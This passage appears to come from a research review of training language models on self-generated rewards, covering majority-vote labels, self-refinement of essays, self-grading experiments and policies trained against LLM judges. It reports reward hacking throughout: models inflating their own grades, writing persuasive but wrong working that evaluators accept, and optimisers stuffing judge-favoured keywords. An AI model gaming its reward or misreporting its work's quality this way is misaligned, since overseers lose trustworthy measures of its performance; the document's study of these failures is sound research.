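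For example, take a batch of 256 prompts with wrong labels on 30% of them, equal gradient lengths, no shrinkage and a signal coherence of 0.022. The denominator is 1 + 255 × 0.022, or 6.61. With an error coherence of 0.0003, R² is 0.3 × 1.02 / 6.61, which gives a misdirection of about 0.22. With an error coherence of 0.045, it is about 0.45. The same calculation for other batch sizes gives:

| Prompts in the batch | Misdirection at error coherence 0.0003 | Misdirection at error coherence 0.045 |
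|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Limit for very large batches | 0.04 | 0.43 |

The two cases look almost the same until a batch has enough prompts for unrelated errors to cancel.

A misdirection of 0.45 turns the update by only 24 degrees, so most of a single step is still in the right direction even when the errors are coherent. Coherent errors do more damage over many steps if each step turns the same way.

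### Comparing voted and true updates

The two lower coherence values in the example are close to what Wilson and colleagues measured on Qwen3-4B-Base before training. True-label gradients had a coherence of 0.022 on prompts with a correct majority and about 0.007 on the other prompts. The voting errors had a coherence of 0.0004 or less, which means they shared a direction no more clearly than random rewards did.

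The researchers compared whole updates by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Even two updates from correct answers differ when they come from different prompts, so a raw cosine below 1 doesn't show that the voted labels changed the update. The researchers therefore split the prompts into halves and measured the cosine between updates from opposite halves, using voted labels for one and true labels for the other (X), true labels for both (Y), and voted labels for both (Z). The corrected cosine, X/√(YZ), estimates how closely the voted-label and true-label updates would agree with unlimited prompts. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, X, Y and Z were 0.834, 0.842 and 0.831, so the corrected cosine was almost exactly 1.

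| Model before training | True against true | Voted against true | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

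Values above 1 result from sampling error. The evidence is strongest for the smallest Qwen model. For the smaller Llama model, the interval still includes a difference of about 23 degrees.

These comparisons leave out prompts on which every response was wrong, because training with correct answers produces no update there. Voting can still produce one by rewarding a popular wrong answer. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the comparisons left out 92 of the 256 prompts because the responses were all right or all wrong. Including them barely changed the corrected cosine (0.985) but raised misdirection in the actual batch from 0.43 to 0.75. The main figures therefore understate voting's effect on the model for prompts it cannot yet solve.

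### Random errors and shared errors

The most direct test of the theory corrupts the same share of correct rewards in two ways. The first flips each reward at random with probability ε, which changes its expected value from r to (1 − 2ε)r + ε. The group baseline removes the constant ε, so the expected update keeps its direction and its length is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected update is 40% of its original length. The second flips the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones.

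| Reward, on Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Responses misgraded | Corrected cosine with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Flips by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Learned reward model | not applicable | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | not applicable | 0.969 |

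At an error rate of 20.4%, random label flips left the direction unchanged, but flips based on length nearly destroyed it. The result for 30% random flips was too noisy for the researchers to give an interval, although the theory predicts a value of 1.

The learned reward model and the self-certainty reward fell slightly short of 1, and their intervals exclude it. Both give higher scores to a certain kind of response on every prompt, such as a confident one, so averaging over more prompts does not remove this bias. On the two Llama models, the adjusted self-certainty reward reached only 0.76 to 0.79.

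Wilson and colleagues conclude that the coherence of label errors, rather than their rate, decides whether self-generated labels can replace correct ones. Their table suggests that the size of the errors and the direction they share also matter. The reward model's errors were slightly more coherent than the errors from flipping labels by length, yet its update stayed far closer to the true one.

It is also unclear how much of the agreement concerns correctness. When the researchers rewarded the answer of one randomly chosen response instead of the majority answer, the corrected cosine was still 0.961. Part of the explanation is that frequent answers are more often right. But voted and true labels also both give zero reward to a response with no readable answer. In the researchers' true-label run on Qwen3-4B-Base, the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first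 eight steps. Some of the shared direction may therefore come from the model learning to finish with an answer in the right format.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems whose labels were all wrong answers generated by the same model. Accuracy was 8–10% lower than with correct labels, and about the same as when they rewarded only the answer's format. They also found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels in an earlier dataset were correct, which had made training look more robust to wrong labels than it was.

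Zhu and Kang's result does not refute the cancellation argument, since a batch with no correct labels has no true signal to outweigh the errors. Their mixed datasets are a fairer test. Accuracy fell by 1.5% with 10% wrong labels and by more than 3% on MATH-500 with half of them wrong. They argue that random flips are unrealistic because real labelling mistakes depend on the question. They did not measure whether the errors in their data shared a direction, so the cause of these losses is unknown.

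### Why true labels still end ahead

Two nearly parallel updates at each step do not guarantee that two runs finish in the same place. After 20 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy on MATH-500 had improved as follows:

| Gain over the starting model | Voted labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Majority of 64 responses | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

Training on majority-vote labels improved the reliability of single responses almost as much as training on true labels did, as expected from sharpening. But it raised majority accuracy only about a quarter as much. Doubling the batch to 512 prompts did not clearly close the gap, so ordinary cancellation within a batch is unlikely to explain it.

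The labels also needed to come from the current policy. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues regraded the run's responses using majority answers from the starting model. These answers were right on 33% of prompts, close to the 35% for current votes, but they delivered only 63% of the true update, while current votes delivered 98%. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that stored votes from the starting model made training more stable without much loss of accuracy. Both findings could hold if stored votes slow learning but prevent the policy from changing its own labels. Current votes would then give a better update at each step but carry a greater risk over a long run.

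### Whether cancellation is compatible with collapse

The cancellation result describes the errors a policy makes at a particular point in training, and those errors can change. Wilson and colleagues' run lasted 26 steps, or about 6,700 prompts. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the harder dataset peaked after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 prompts and then collapsed. The models and settings differed, but the gradient measurements probably stop before collapse would occur.

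There were already small signs of divergence. The judge-truth gap grew from 9 to 15 percentage points in the voted run but stayed at 9 to 10 in the true-label run. The voted policy's entropy rose sharply after step 15, which the researchers did not analyse. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true signal. The errors therefore built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

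That small overlap would not cause collapse by itself. If the cosines stayed at 0.030 and 0.400, the ratio of accumulated error to accumulated signal would level off at √(0.030/0.400), or about 27%, of the single-step ratio. The single-step ratio ranged from 0.24 to 0.64 at the three points the researchers measured, so the accumulated error would settle at roughly 7% to 17% of the accumulated signal. For collapse to occur, the errors must become more coherent or the true signal must weaken as the model runs out of things it can easily learn.

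*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives direct evidence that errors can become shared across problems. It followed majority-vote training on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, one of the five models whose voted and true updates agreed before training. By the end, the model answered 1 to nearly every problem. The training reward had risen from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy had fallen from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer really is 1. The errors were at first specific to each problem, but as this answer spread, wrong votes on different problems increasingly rewarded the same behaviour.

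Shared errors could plausibly start on the prompts that the gradient comparison left out, because a shortcut most easily produces the majority answer on hard problems. This is a conjecture, since nobody has traced the first shared errors back to particular prompts.

Taking more samples per prompt does not prevent a wrong majority label when the policy prefers the wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates such errors from those caused by an unlucky sample. Suppose there are two possible answers and 33 responses. If each response is right with probability 0.7, the chance of a wrong vote is at most about 7%, by the paper's bound. If each is right with probability 0.3, the chance is at least 93%, and more responses raise it further.

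In He and colleagues' experiments, runs with more samples per prompt collapsed sooner, so unlucky samples cannot be the main cause of collapse. Runs with 32 responses per prompt collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with 8 or fewer stayed stable for the whole pass through the data.

Wilson and colleagues predict that voting should fail where many prompts share a misconception, or where training repeats the same prompts until their errors accumulate. The first prediction follows from the formula, but Wilson and colleagues measured gradients only on mathematics problems. The second is complicated by results from He and colleagues, who trained on subsets of different sizes for 600 steps with 32 prompts per step. Training collapsed on subsets of 512 or more problems, even though the model saw most problems in the largest subset only once. It did not collapse on subsets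 of 32 or 128, where the model saw each problem about 600 or 150 times.

Training repeatedly on the same problems entrenched mistakes on those problems. In a run on 32 problems chosen because the majority was usually wrong, every vote was wrong after 100 steps, yet accuracy on two separate tests still improved. Errors that accumulate on particular prompts therefore need not spread to others and ruin the policy, probably because votes on a small set of problems soon become unanimous and the updates stop.

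### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers still need to measure error coherence throughout a run that is known to collapse. They could train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes and, at every checkpoint, compute voted and true gradients on the same held-out problems, which would need to include some with no correct response. If shared errors cause collapse, error coherence should rise before accuracy falls. If accuracy falls first, the rise in coherence is more likely a consequence of the collapse.

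Timing alone would not prove the cause, so the researchers should also split the run into two branches shortly before its expected collapse. One would continue with ordinary votes. The other would have the same numbers of wrong labels and misgraded responses, but its wrong labels would be specific to each problem and would exclude any answer that was becoming common across problems. If only the ordinary branch collapsed, shared errors would be the cause. If both collapsed at about the same time, the cancellation argument would explain the early gains but not the failure.

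## Models that grade their own answers

In majority voting, the trainer counts the model's answers without asking the model to evaluate them. In a more literal form of self-judging, the model rates its own answer, with a score or a yes or no, and is trained to raise that rating. Whether this works depends largely on how easily the model can raise the rating without improving the answer.

### Revising essays without any training

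Self-refinement uses the same cycle of critique and rewriting as the first stage of Constitutional AI but doesn't train a model on the results, so any change in the model's behaviour comes from the text that accumulates in the conversation. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, applied self-refinement to 23 human-written college application essays.

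1. One copy of the model acted as judge. It read the essay and a rubric, wrote feedback, and gave scores from 1 to 10.
2. A second copy of the same model acted as author and rewrote the essay using the feedback and scores.
3. The new essay went back to the judge, and the loop ran for five revisions.

Three human annotators then graded every version with the same rubric. No annotator saw two versions from the same run of revisions. Pan and colleagues also had the same model grade each essay in a fresh conversation, without the earlier drafts and feedback. They call this grader the offline judge and the one inside the loop the online judge.

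With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the online judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. Over the revisions, the online judge's scores climbed and then levelled off at a high value, while the human scores ended lower. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. The two judges had the same weights and rubric, so the inflation must have come from the conversation. This is in effect label drift without training, because the grade for a text depends on what came before it.

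In one published run, the grades were both inflated and noisy. The first revision of an essay about leading a school choral-speaking team was mostly paraphrase, yet the judge raised the mark for details from 5 to 8. The second revision changed some adjectives and added two closing sentences about leadership, and the mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. On the third revision, the author returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered the marks for depth and details.

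Pan and colleagues then varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. When author and judge saw the same number of rounds, the online judge's scores diverged from the human ones, and more so with three shared rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of one model reading the same history misread the rubric in the same way, so the author makes changes that the judge overrates. But each setting had only 23 runs, and a gap that is significant in one setting and not in another may not differ reliably between the two. A simpler explanation for part of the inflation is that a judge that can see its own earlier advice may give credit for following it.

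Human raters and the judge agreed best on grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores kept rising. On depth, details and style, human scores either levelled off after about one revision or fell. The problem was smaller with GPT-4, which still gave inflated scores but whose later essays also scored higher with humans.

### Do newer judges still go easy on their own work?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now of historical interest, and two models are too few to show that greater capability solves the problem. The closest later test suggests that greater capability does not solve it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5, and found that models rated their own incorrect code more favourably when it appeared as their previous turn in the conversation than when a user presented the same code in a new conversation.

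It is less clear what triggers the bias. Khullar and colleagues found that simply telling a model it had written something had little effect. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that the label shifted scores for research proposals, while who had actually written the proposal made no significant difference. The direction of the shift depended on which quality was being scored. The tasks differ, so both results may be right, but a developer could not rely on hiding the author's name to fix the problem.

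Seeing a low earlier score can also make a judge harsher. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Scores fell for seven of the eight models, by up to 0.7 points, and in a test on one model and task, a warning to ignore the extra information did not help. This makes the essay result a little more surprising, because the earlier scores in that conversation were mostly lower than the later ones, so anchoring would have held the later scores down.

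Whether refinement improves answers is a separate question from whether the judge inflates its scores. *FinLFQA* (2025) found that refinement using only a model's own feedback worsened answers to long-form finance questions for every model tested. Feedback from a much larger model did help Llama-3.2-3B.

The same kind of divergence has occurred in a production system. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote a model's instructions to raise a judge's scores. Because the judge gave weight to certain keywords, the optimiser added a rigid preamble full of them to every explanation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. An instruction like this persists across later inputs, so it does wider damage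 than one badly revised essay, although a person can read the instruction and remove it.

### When the grade becomes the reward

Pan and colleagues' author could influence its score only by changing the essay. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, removed that limit by letting the policy write the number that rewarded it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions:

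| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarising a news article in one sentence. The external score was correctness for the first two tasks and ROUGE for the summaries. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds over 100 examples.

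The last two conditions are the useful ones to compare. In both, the model answers the same prompts and then grades its answers, so a difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward.

On summarisation with Llama, the reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while the external score stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average grade minus the average external score, reached about 0.92 on summarisation and 0.20 on film reviews in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition, it was about 0.55 on summarisation and close to zero or negative on the other two tasks.

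Africa and Ting attribute the difference between tasks to ambiguity, reasoning that a guaranteed high grade is more attractive when the model is unsure how good its answer is. This may be true, but their results are not enough to show it. Grades cannot exceed 1, so inflation cannot exceed 1 minus the external score. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly and always gives itself full marks has an inflation of only 0.20, even though it fully controls its reward. ROUGE also exaggerates the summarisation figure, because good summaries usually share only some of the reference's wording and so score well below 1. The increase from 0.55 to 0.92 is better evidence than either figure alone, since both are measured the same way.

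The 0.55 shows that ignoring the grade does not make it accurate. The training method explains why. It is REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning that multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of everything the model wrote by the reward minus a running average b. In the Honest condition the reward R(y) depends only on the answer y. The average push on the grade g, for a given answer, is therefore

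$$(R(y)-b)\sum_g \pi(g|y)\,\nabla \log \pi(g|y) = (R(y)-b)\,\nabla \sum_g \pi(g|y) = 0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible grades add up to 1. Training neither rewards nor corrects a high grade, so any overconfidence the model started with can remain. The name "honest" slightly overstates this condition, because honesty would require a reward for grades that match the external score.

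### The dominance lemma

Africa and Ting prove that inflating the grade is the best strategy if the reward lies between 0 and 1, the agent can always take an action a_w that manipulates the measurement and yields a reward of 1, and actions that work on the task yield an expected reward of at most r_task < 1.

The agent maximises the sum of its future rewards, where each step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If it manipulates the measurement at every step, it collects

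$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

No strategy can do better, since no single reward exceeds 1. Now suppose the agent works on the task once and behaves optimally afterwards. It collects at most r_task now and at most γ/(1−γ) later. Since 1/(1−γ) equals 1 + γ/(1−γ), the later terms cancel, and manipulation wins by at least

$$1 - r_{task} > 0$$

If honest work earns at most 0.8, each honest step costs the agent at least 0.2, however much it values the future.

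The proof is short because its assumptions nearly imply its conclusion. If an action that earns full reward is always available, then taking it is optimal. Whether real training finds that action is an empirical question. In the Selfgrade condition it was easy to find, because the model only had to write a higher number.

The lemma also doesn't determine what happens to performance on the task. In the self-grading set-up, an action consists of an answer and a grade, and any answer given full marks receives a reward of 1, whether it is good or nonsense. This is consistent with Mistral-7B's arithmetic results, where it reached an accuracy of 0.75 while still inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the manipulation as additive sources of reward. But accuracy can increase the reward only while the grade is below its maximum, and only if the model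 still tends to give correct answers higher grades. After that, the reward doesn't keep accuracy from falling. As the running average approaches 1, the credit for a full grade approaches zero and learning mostly stops.

### Tampering with a measurement and exploiting a flawed one

Wireheading means manipulating the process that produces the reward. The word comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains kept stimulating themselves and neglected food. Africa and Ting treat it as a special case of reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. In ordinary reward hacking, the measurement works as built but captures the goal badly, so an essay can score well by being full of keywords that a judge rewards.

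A better rubric might stop a judge from rewarding keywords, but no rubric would help in the Selfgrade condition, because nothing makes the model apply it. In that condition, the designers have to get the grade from something other than the policy.

The word "wireheading" arguably suggests more cunning than this result supports. The designers defined the reward as the number the model writes, and the model wrote a large number, so the experiment can be read as an extreme case of a badly chosen reward, with no tampering. The prediction is the same on either reading, because it depends only on whether the policy can raise the reward without changing the quality of the answer.

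The experiment also covers only two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and one very simple form of manipulation. Africa and Ting warn that removing the link between grade and reward may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their own grades to influence deployment decisions.

### Asking the model whether its answer is correct

Reinforcement learning from meta-evaluation (RLME), a method from 2026, gives the policy less direct control over its grade. After the policy writes a solution, the trainer shows it to an evaluator, adds the question "Is the answer correct?", and measures the probability that the next word is "Yes". The evaluator can be the current policy or a separate frozen model. It answers without first working through the problem.

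The reward is the logarithm of that probability, and the baseline is the average reward over six solutions to each problem. In an invented example, suppose four solutions get a probability of 0.9, one gets 0.5 and one gets 0.01. The rewards are about −0.11, −0.69 and −4.61, with an average of −0.95. Subtracting the average gives credits of about +0.85 for each of the four solutions at 0.9, +0.26 for the one at 0.5 and −3.65 for the one at 0.01. Because of the logarithm, the method mostly suppresses solutions the evaluator clearly rejects, and it barely distinguishes between solutions with high and very high probabilities.

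On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, RLME raised accuracy from about 30% to above 90%, close to what training on the true answers achieved. The choice of policy affected the results much more than the choice of evaluator, and using the current policy as its own evaluator did no noticeable harm. These results are far better than those in the Selfgrade condition, and they show that a model's judgements of its own answers can help indicate whether they are correct.

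Longer runs collapsed. The policy learned to write solutions that the evaluator accepted whether or not they were right. In one published example, a customer has ordered food and wants to know how much more to buy to reach an 18-dollar minimum. The order comes to 15 dollars, so the answer is 3. The policy gave 12 as the answer before any working, added the order up to 18 dollars, and then wrote that 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. The working makes no sense, but it ends at the number given at the start, and an evaluator that has to reply immediately may accept the solution because the two numbers match.

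Using several evaluators did not prevent the collapse, perhaps because they made the same mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that answers that fool a model's own judgement can also fool a judge from another model family. Stopping training early did prevent the collapse, as it had for majority voting. Putting the true answer into 1% of the evaluator's prompts also largely prevented it.

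### Why so few true answers could be enough

One per cent sounds too little to matter, and the logarithm offers a possible explanation. Suppose that without the true answer, the evaluator gives a correct solution a probability of 0.9 and a persuasive wrong one 0.99. The wrong solution then gains ln(0.99/0.9), or about 0.095. Suppose that with the true answer in front of it, the evaluator gives the correct solution 0.99 and the wrong one 0.0001. The wrong solution now loses ln(0.99/0.0001), or about 9.2. If a is the share of prompts that contain the true answer, persuasion stops paying when

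$$a \times 9.2 > (1-a) \times 0.095$$

which happens at a share of about 1%. With the plain probability as the reward, the gain would be 0.09 and the loss 0.99, and the share would have to exceed 8%.

I chose these probabilities for convenience, so the match with the published 1% is no evidence for the explanation. 

The calculation shows why a rare check can have a large effect when the penalty for failing it is severe. It assumes that the policy cannot tell which solutions will be checked against the true answer. That seems to hold here, because the answer appears only in the evaluator's prompt.

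### What the evaluator's question leaves out

The wording of the question matters too. In another RLME experiment, the researchers gave the policy the true answer along with each problem during training, then a random answer at test time. Policies trained on true labels, or on "Is the answer correct?", tended to produce reasoning that led to whatever answer they were given, since copying the supplied answer had earned full reward under both. A policy trained on a question about whether the solution leads logically to its answer mostly ignored the random answer and was right more than 80% of the time.

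A third experiment started with a reward for matching the reference answer and added questions about whether the answer relied only on the supplied passage. Accuracy on a test of faithfulness to misleading passages was 70.4% with the added questions, compared with 61.8% for the matching reward alone. However, average accuracy on the reading tests used in training was lower, at 57.0% compared with 62.1%. Most of that loss came from one test that requires calculation or counting, where accuracy was 24.2% instead of 50.7%. The extra questions may have discouraged answers that the passage implies but does not state.

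### How directly the policy controls its reward

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The judge was a frozen copy of the model that saw only the final answer. They tried four judging prompts. Under the three less explicit ones, the model being trained found ways to fool the judge. Under the most explicit one, training closely followed a run with a formal checker. They had refined the prompts to reduce false positives, which a program can identify on Countdown. It would be harder to find such a prompt for essays.

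| Source of the grade | How the policy can raise it without a better answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge in a shared conversation, no training | Revise in ways the same model overrates | Human scores stall or fall within five revisions (GPT-3.5) |
| Frozen copy that sees only the final answer | Find wrong answers the copy accepts | Exploited under three prompts of four |
| Probability of "Yes" after reading the whole solution | Write persuasive working | Large real gains, then collapse |
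| The policy's own written grade | Write a higher number | Grades near the maximum, little or no learning on summaries |

The pattern in the trained cases is roughly what one would expect. When a policy can raise its grade just by outputting a different number, training puts little pressure on it to learn the task first. If it has to produce a convincing solution instead, the easiest way for a weak policy to be more convincing is often to be right, so accuracy rises until persuading the evaluator becomes easier than being right. RLME's reward also never trains the word "Yes" directly. It trains the solution, and the evaluator changes only because it shares weights with the policy, whereas every update in the Selfgrade condition acts on the grade itself.

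These experiments used different models, tasks and training methods, so the ordering is only suggestive. It does lead to a prediction that could be tested on a single model. Freezing the judge should remove most of the inflation in the Selfgrade condition, because the policy could no longer set its own reward. It should help much less in RLME, where the policy can inflate its reward by exploiting mistakes the evaluator already makes.

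The size of the incentive to inflate grades also matters. In *StraTA* (2026), a method for training agents on multi-step tasks, the agent's judgement of its own steps adds a small bonus to the reward for completing the task. Over the first 50 training steps, the accuracy of those judgements rose from 72.6% to 90.1%, as measured by GPT-5.5. If the bonus has weight κ and the grade runs from 0 to 1, inflating the grade can add at most κ to the total reward, so it doesn't benefit the agent if it reduces the outcome reward by more than κ. The agent could still inflate its grades without doing worse at the task, which is why the independent check on their accuracy was needed.

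## Self-play against a judge without reference answers

A judge without reference answers sees only a question and a proposed solution. RLME used such a judge, and its long runs collapsed once the policy learned to write solutions that the judge wrongly accepted. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had noticed the underlying weakness three years earlier in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. GPT-4 could solve an elementary mathematics problem on its own, yet it misjudged answers to the same problem because those answers misled it. In a test on ten mathematics questions, it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 6 when it reasoned step by step and to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution.

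C. Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measures what happens when a policy trains against this weakness, and tests a remedy.

### The loop and the hidden-answer audit

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, as both policy and judge on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 128 training questions. It returns only a final answer and a short trace of its working, with its longer reasoning mode switched off.
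2. The same model, under a grading prompt, scores each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance. The prompt asks for strict grading and tells the judge to solve the problem independently.
3. The trainer pairs an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question and updates the policy with DPO.
4. The updated policy goes through the same steps once more.

Zhou then audited the policy on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, which were not used in training. A program compared each final answer with the reference answer. Because the reference answers never appeared in a prompt or affected a reward, neither the policy nor the judge could adapt to them. The method needs trusted labels only for the audit.

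Over the two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate on the test questions rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. These are averages over three random seeds.

### How large the gap can become

As before, p is the policy's accuracy and f the judge's false-positive rate. If m is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, then

$$\text{acceptance} = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

Subtracting p gives the judge-truth gap:

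$$\text{acceptance} - p = (1-p)f - pm \;\le\; 1-p$$

The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer. In the main experiment, the gap after training was 94 − 20 = 74 points, out of a possible 80. Since m cannot be negative, the judge must have accepted at least 0.74/0.80, or about 93%, of the wrong answers.

Zhou gives more detail for a subset of 128 questions, which allows a closer check of the formula. On that subset, the trained policy's accuracy was 0.299 and the judge's false-positive rate was 0.89. The formula therefore gives a gap of 0.701 × 0.89 − 0.299m, or 0.624 − 0.299m, where m is the fraction of correct answers the judge rejected. This matches the reported gap of 0.609 if m is about 5%.

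Zhou calls the limit falsifiable, but it follows from the definitions, so no experiment could break it. Experiments can test whether training pushes the gap towards the limit, and on the same subset it did so for all four sizes of Qwen3:

| Policy and judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Acceptance after | Gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 18.0% | 15.9% | 79.4% | 63.5 points | 84.1 points |
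| 4 billion | 30.5% | 29.9% | 90.9% | 60.9 points | 70.1 points |
| 8 billion | 32.0% | 33.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 points | 66.9 points |
| 14 billion | 42.2% | 39.1% | 92.2% | 53.1 points | 60.9 points |

The 8-billion-parameter judge started with the lowest false-positive rate, 44%, but ended closest to the limit, so its better initial judgement gave little protection.

### Whether the judge changed or the answers did

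A control run used the same data and algorithm but rewarded answers for matching the reference. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. In the run with the judge's reward, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from optimising against the judge, not from DPO or the questions.

When one model both writes and grades answers, a rising acceptance rate could mean that the policy exploits the judge or that the judge's labels have drifted. To distinguish these, Zhou gave the answers to judges not involved in the training. Llama-3.1-8B's false-positive rate rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma-3-12B's from 76% to 92%. These judges' weights had not changed, so the answers must have become more persuasive. Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the policy's own family, accepted 77% of the trained policy's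 wrong answers.

The accepted mistakes were shorter on average than those from before the second round, so a preference for longer answers cannot explain them. They were cleanly laid out, but the arithmetic was wrong.

Some judges also accept fixed phrases as correct answers, which is an easier problem to fix. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined a training run that had collapsed into replies such as "Thought process:". They found that many judges accept such a phrase, or even a lone colon, although the prompt contains the reference answer. They brought one judge's error rate on these phrases close to zero by adding 20,000 contentless opening sentences to its training data as negative examples. A developer can also filter out a known phrase, but detecting one wrong sum in a neat solution requires checking the sum.

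A policy also finds plausible mistakes far more easily than it finds magic phrases. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often the starting policy writes a phrase by how often the judge accepts it, and used the product to predict which phrase the policy would exploit first. The prediction was right in all 12 of the main runs in which exploitation occurred, while predictions from the judge's acceptance rate alone were right in six. But their original policy produced such phrases in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so they had to plant the phrases in its training data. Zhou's policy needed no planting, because about half of all its samples were accepted mistakes before training began. About 80% of its answers were wrong, and the judge accepted roughly 65% of those.

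### How much depends on the set-up

Zhou's paper is a single-author preprint, and its main result comes from a model with its reasoning mode off, which kept accuracy near 20%. The same model solves 93% of the questions when it can reason at length, so the judge's score could exceed its true accuracy by at most 7 points. A developer training a reasoning model on school mathematics can therefore expect much less inflation than the main result suggests.

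On harder problems, the gap can be large even with full reasoning. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and then judge them, with no training. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 points higher than the pass rate on hidden tests. When the judge picked its favourite of 16, this gap grew to 59 points, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap also depended heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions. On the same programs, a Llama judge's gap after selection was −11 points under a strict instruction and +72 points under a lenient one.

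Zhou repeated the loop with Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge, using five random seeds, and inflation occurred in three of the five runs. In those three, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points and the false-positive rate climbed from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two, acceptance fell slightly. Accuracy stayed at about 24% in all five. The inflated runs also produced longer answers, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to more than 40%. Qwen's accepted mistakes had become shorter, so the two policies were probably not exploiting exactly the same weakness.

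The best independent evidence comes from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026). Wang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, and let them write out normal solutions. Frozen judges scored the solutions without seeing reference answers. The table shows some results for the smaller model on 200 held-out questions.

| Judge | Acceptance, start to step 150 | Accuracy, start to step 150 |
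|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 60% to 88% | 33% to 30% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 59% to 94% | 33% to 21% |
| Reward for correct answers | not applicable | 33% to 32% |

The rows where accuracy fell are evidence against the judges, but the rows where it stayed flat are not, because this small policy did not measurably improve even when rewarded for correct answers. Rewarding correct answers raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by about 5 points, but no judge produced a detectable gain with that policy.

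The accepted mistakes can look ordinary. In one example, a question asks how many pictures three children drew altogether. The policy correctly works out 5, 8 and 28 but adds them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepts the solution.

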